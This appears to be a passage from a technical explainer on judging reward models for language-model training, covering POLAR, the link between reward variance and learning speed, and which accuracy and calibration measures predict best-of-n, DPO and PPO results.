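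Some of the clearest evidence against relying on preference tests comes from POLAR, an unusual reward model that scores a response by how well it matches a reference answer. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, first trained it to tell whether two responses came from the same language model, then fine-tuned it on human rankings. The versions with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters predicted preferences about equally well, scoring 79.8% and 81.0% on science and technology questions and 85.5% each on creative writing. The team used PPO to train four policies with each version and averaged the results on 20 tests.

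| Policy | Before PPO | With POLAR 1.8B | With POLAR 7B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3 8B | 56.5 | 62.6 | 63.2 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.4 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.0 | 60.4 | 60.9 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64.5 | 68.6 | 70.5 | 1.9 |

The larger version's advantage is small for two of the four policies, although Dou and colleagues call it significant. For Llama, about 60% of the advantage comes from three chat tests graded by language models. The comparison of reward models trained with and without the first stage is more convincing. Without that stage, the reward models still predicted preferences competitively, but the InternLM policy's average score fell from 62.6 to 59.5 with the small version and from 63.2 to 60.8 with the large one. These results may not carry over to ordinary reward models, because POLAR needs a reference answer for every prompt.

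### Why a policy can learn slowly from an accurate reward model

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on how far apart the scores are. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning uses the differences between them.

The simplest case is a policy with one adjustable parameter $\theta_y$ for each response $y$ to a prompt. A higher $\theta_y$ makes that response more likely. Let $\bar r$ be the average score of the policy's responses. Without a KL penalty, the effect of $\theta_y$ on the average score is

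$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

Training moves each parameter in proportion to this quantity. Responses that score above average become more likely, those below average become less likely, and a response at exactly the average stays put. If every response that the policy is likely to write scores close to the average, all of these pushes are tiny. In the limit of small steps, the average score rises at a speed equal to the sum of their squares:

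$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)^2 \;\le\; \sum_y \pi(y)\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)^2 = \mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]$$

The right-hand side is the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses. It limits how fast the policy can learn, regardless of the reward model's accuracy.

A language model shares its parameters across responses, which makes the proof harder because a small initial gradient could in principle grow quickly. Razin and colleagues show that it can't when the variance is low, because the quantities that control its growth are also small. The time needed for any given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power $-1/3$, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time by a factor of 10. The result applies to improvements in the true reward as well as in the reward model's score.

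Here is an example with four possible responses. The policy writes the poor, fair and good ones equally often and practically never writes gibberish.

| Response | True quality | Narrow reward model | Wide reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor | 1 | 2.98 | 1.5 |
| Fair | 2 | 2.99 | 1.0 |
| Good | 3 | 3.00 | 3.0 |

The narrow model ranks all six pairs correctly. The wide model ranks poor above fair, so its accuracy is 83%. Over the three responses the policy writes, the variance of the scores is about 0.00007 for the narrow model and 0.72 for the wide one. One update with a step size of 1 raises the share of good responses from 33.3% to 33.4% with the narrow model and to 47.2% with the wide one. Average quality rises by 0.002 with the narrow model and by 0.19 with the wide one.

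The narrow model works better with a worse policy, such as one that writes half gibberish and half poor responses. The narrow model's scores for the two differ by 2.98 points and the wide model's by only 1.5, so the policy at first improves about twice as fast with the narrow model. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that the better of two reward models for one starting policy can be far worse for another. A ranking of reward models that ignores the policy therefore can't reliably show which one will work better for a particular policy.

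A perfectly accurate reward model can provably make learning arbitrarily slow, while an almost completely inaccurate one can make it fast. The inaccurate model only has to score one excellent response much higher than all the others. This is an extreme case, but it shows that accuracy alone doesn't guarantee fast learning. For best-of-n, however, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, because only the order of the scores matters, not the size of the gaps between them.

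Reward variance also depends on the scale of the scores, since multiplying every score by $c$ multiplies the variance by $c^2$. If the narrow model's scores were multiplied by 100, the three usual responses would score 298, 299 and 300, and the policy would at first improve a third faster than with the wide model. A reward model that looks bad may therefore partly be badly scaled. Dividing an over-confident reward model's scores by a fitted temperature of 1.66 improves its calibration but cuts its reward variance by a factor of 2.8, which slows learning unless the developer adjusts the training settings.

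However, rescaling weakens the KL penalty and magnifies any errors in the scores. In the example, a single gibberish response would also score about 300 points below everything else and dominate the update. To compare reward models fairly, Razin and colleagues first put all their scores on a common scale. The result measures how much of a reward model's range falls on the responses this policy writes.

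Their main experiment used a policy with 2.8 billion parameters and a public reward model, ArmoRM, as the source of the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other models. A sixth was an altered copy of ArmoRM with the same rankings but compressed scores.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
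|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed copy of ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses. The compressed copy did worse than the less accurate reward models, and for the first couple of passes a trained reward model beat ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the true reward leveled off sooner under the trained reward models and sometimes fell, so the advantage of high variance was partly temporary.

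Much of the negative correlation comes from the compressed copy, which no developer would build. On the policy's own responses, the five ordinary reward models rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy, so we can't tell from the experiment which of the two helped. The experiment does cast doubt on accuracy measured on other models' responses, which is what most benchmarks report. Of the five, the reward model with the highest accuracy on other models' responses (76.2%) had the lowest accuracy on the policy's own.

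High reward variance isn't enough to produce a better language model either. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several policies against four public reward models. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4%, had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but not the largest rise in true reward. The best reward model depended on the policy. The policies in these experiments had at most about 3 billion parameters, and a reward model again supplied the true reward.

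### Which measurements to use

For best-of-n, the most useful measurement is accuracy on the kind of prompt the system will face. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on mathematics pairs correlated at 0.61 with best-of-n results in mathematics, while the correlations for chat, code and safety pairs were no higher than 0.35. An overall benchmark average can therefore hide a reward model's accuracy on the relevant category. Testing with five responses per prompt instead of two predicted results slightly better, but the improvement was smaller than the margin of error.

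Accuracy on human votes is the best-supported measure for choosing a reward model to label DPO pairs, and the model's weakest category deserves particular attention. Frick and colleagues got their highest correlation with the final ratings, 0.80, when they summarized each reward model by its lower category scores instead of its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. They tried many summaries on nine reward models, so luck probably raised that correlation somewhat.

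How well a reward model ranked whole chatbots, on the other hand, predicted almost nothing about the score of the policy trained on its labels. Skywork's older 27-billion-parameter model ranked the 20 chatbots in the hard-prompt votes with a correlation of 0.95, but matched only 56.6% of individual votes, and its policy scored 1173. InternLM2 7B ranked the chatbots less well, with a correlation of 0.76, but matched 62.1% of the votes, and its policy scored 1204. Ranking chatbots averages over thousands of responses, which cancels errors that do harm when the reward model labels one pair at a time.

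For reinforcement learning, a developer needs measurements on the policy's own responses. In the experiment with ArmoRM, the average of reward variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with the gain in true reward, higher than either alone. This result comes from only six reward models and one pass of training, so the exact figure means little, but it is reasonable to want both. Wen and colleagues, however, found that sampling test responses from the policy didn't consistently improve predictions, and that the quality of the responses mattered more. For PPO, the most informative pairs contained a very good response and a middling one, presumably because PPO moves the policy toward responses near the top of the range. For best-of-n, pairs with a middling response and a poor one were more informative.

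A public benchmark can still rule out bad reward models before reinforcement learning, as the results with reversed labels show. To choose among good ones, the safest test is to train a policy briefly with each one and have people compare the resulting policies. This is far more expensive than computing accuracy, but it can prevent a full training run with the wrong reward model, which is also expensive.

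Expected calibration error (ECE) predicted results poorly in the tests by Wen and colleagues, correlating at only 0.17 with best-of-n results and 0.06 with PPO results. However, they ran PPO without a KL penalty, and none of these studies tested whether calibration predicts results when the penalty is strong.
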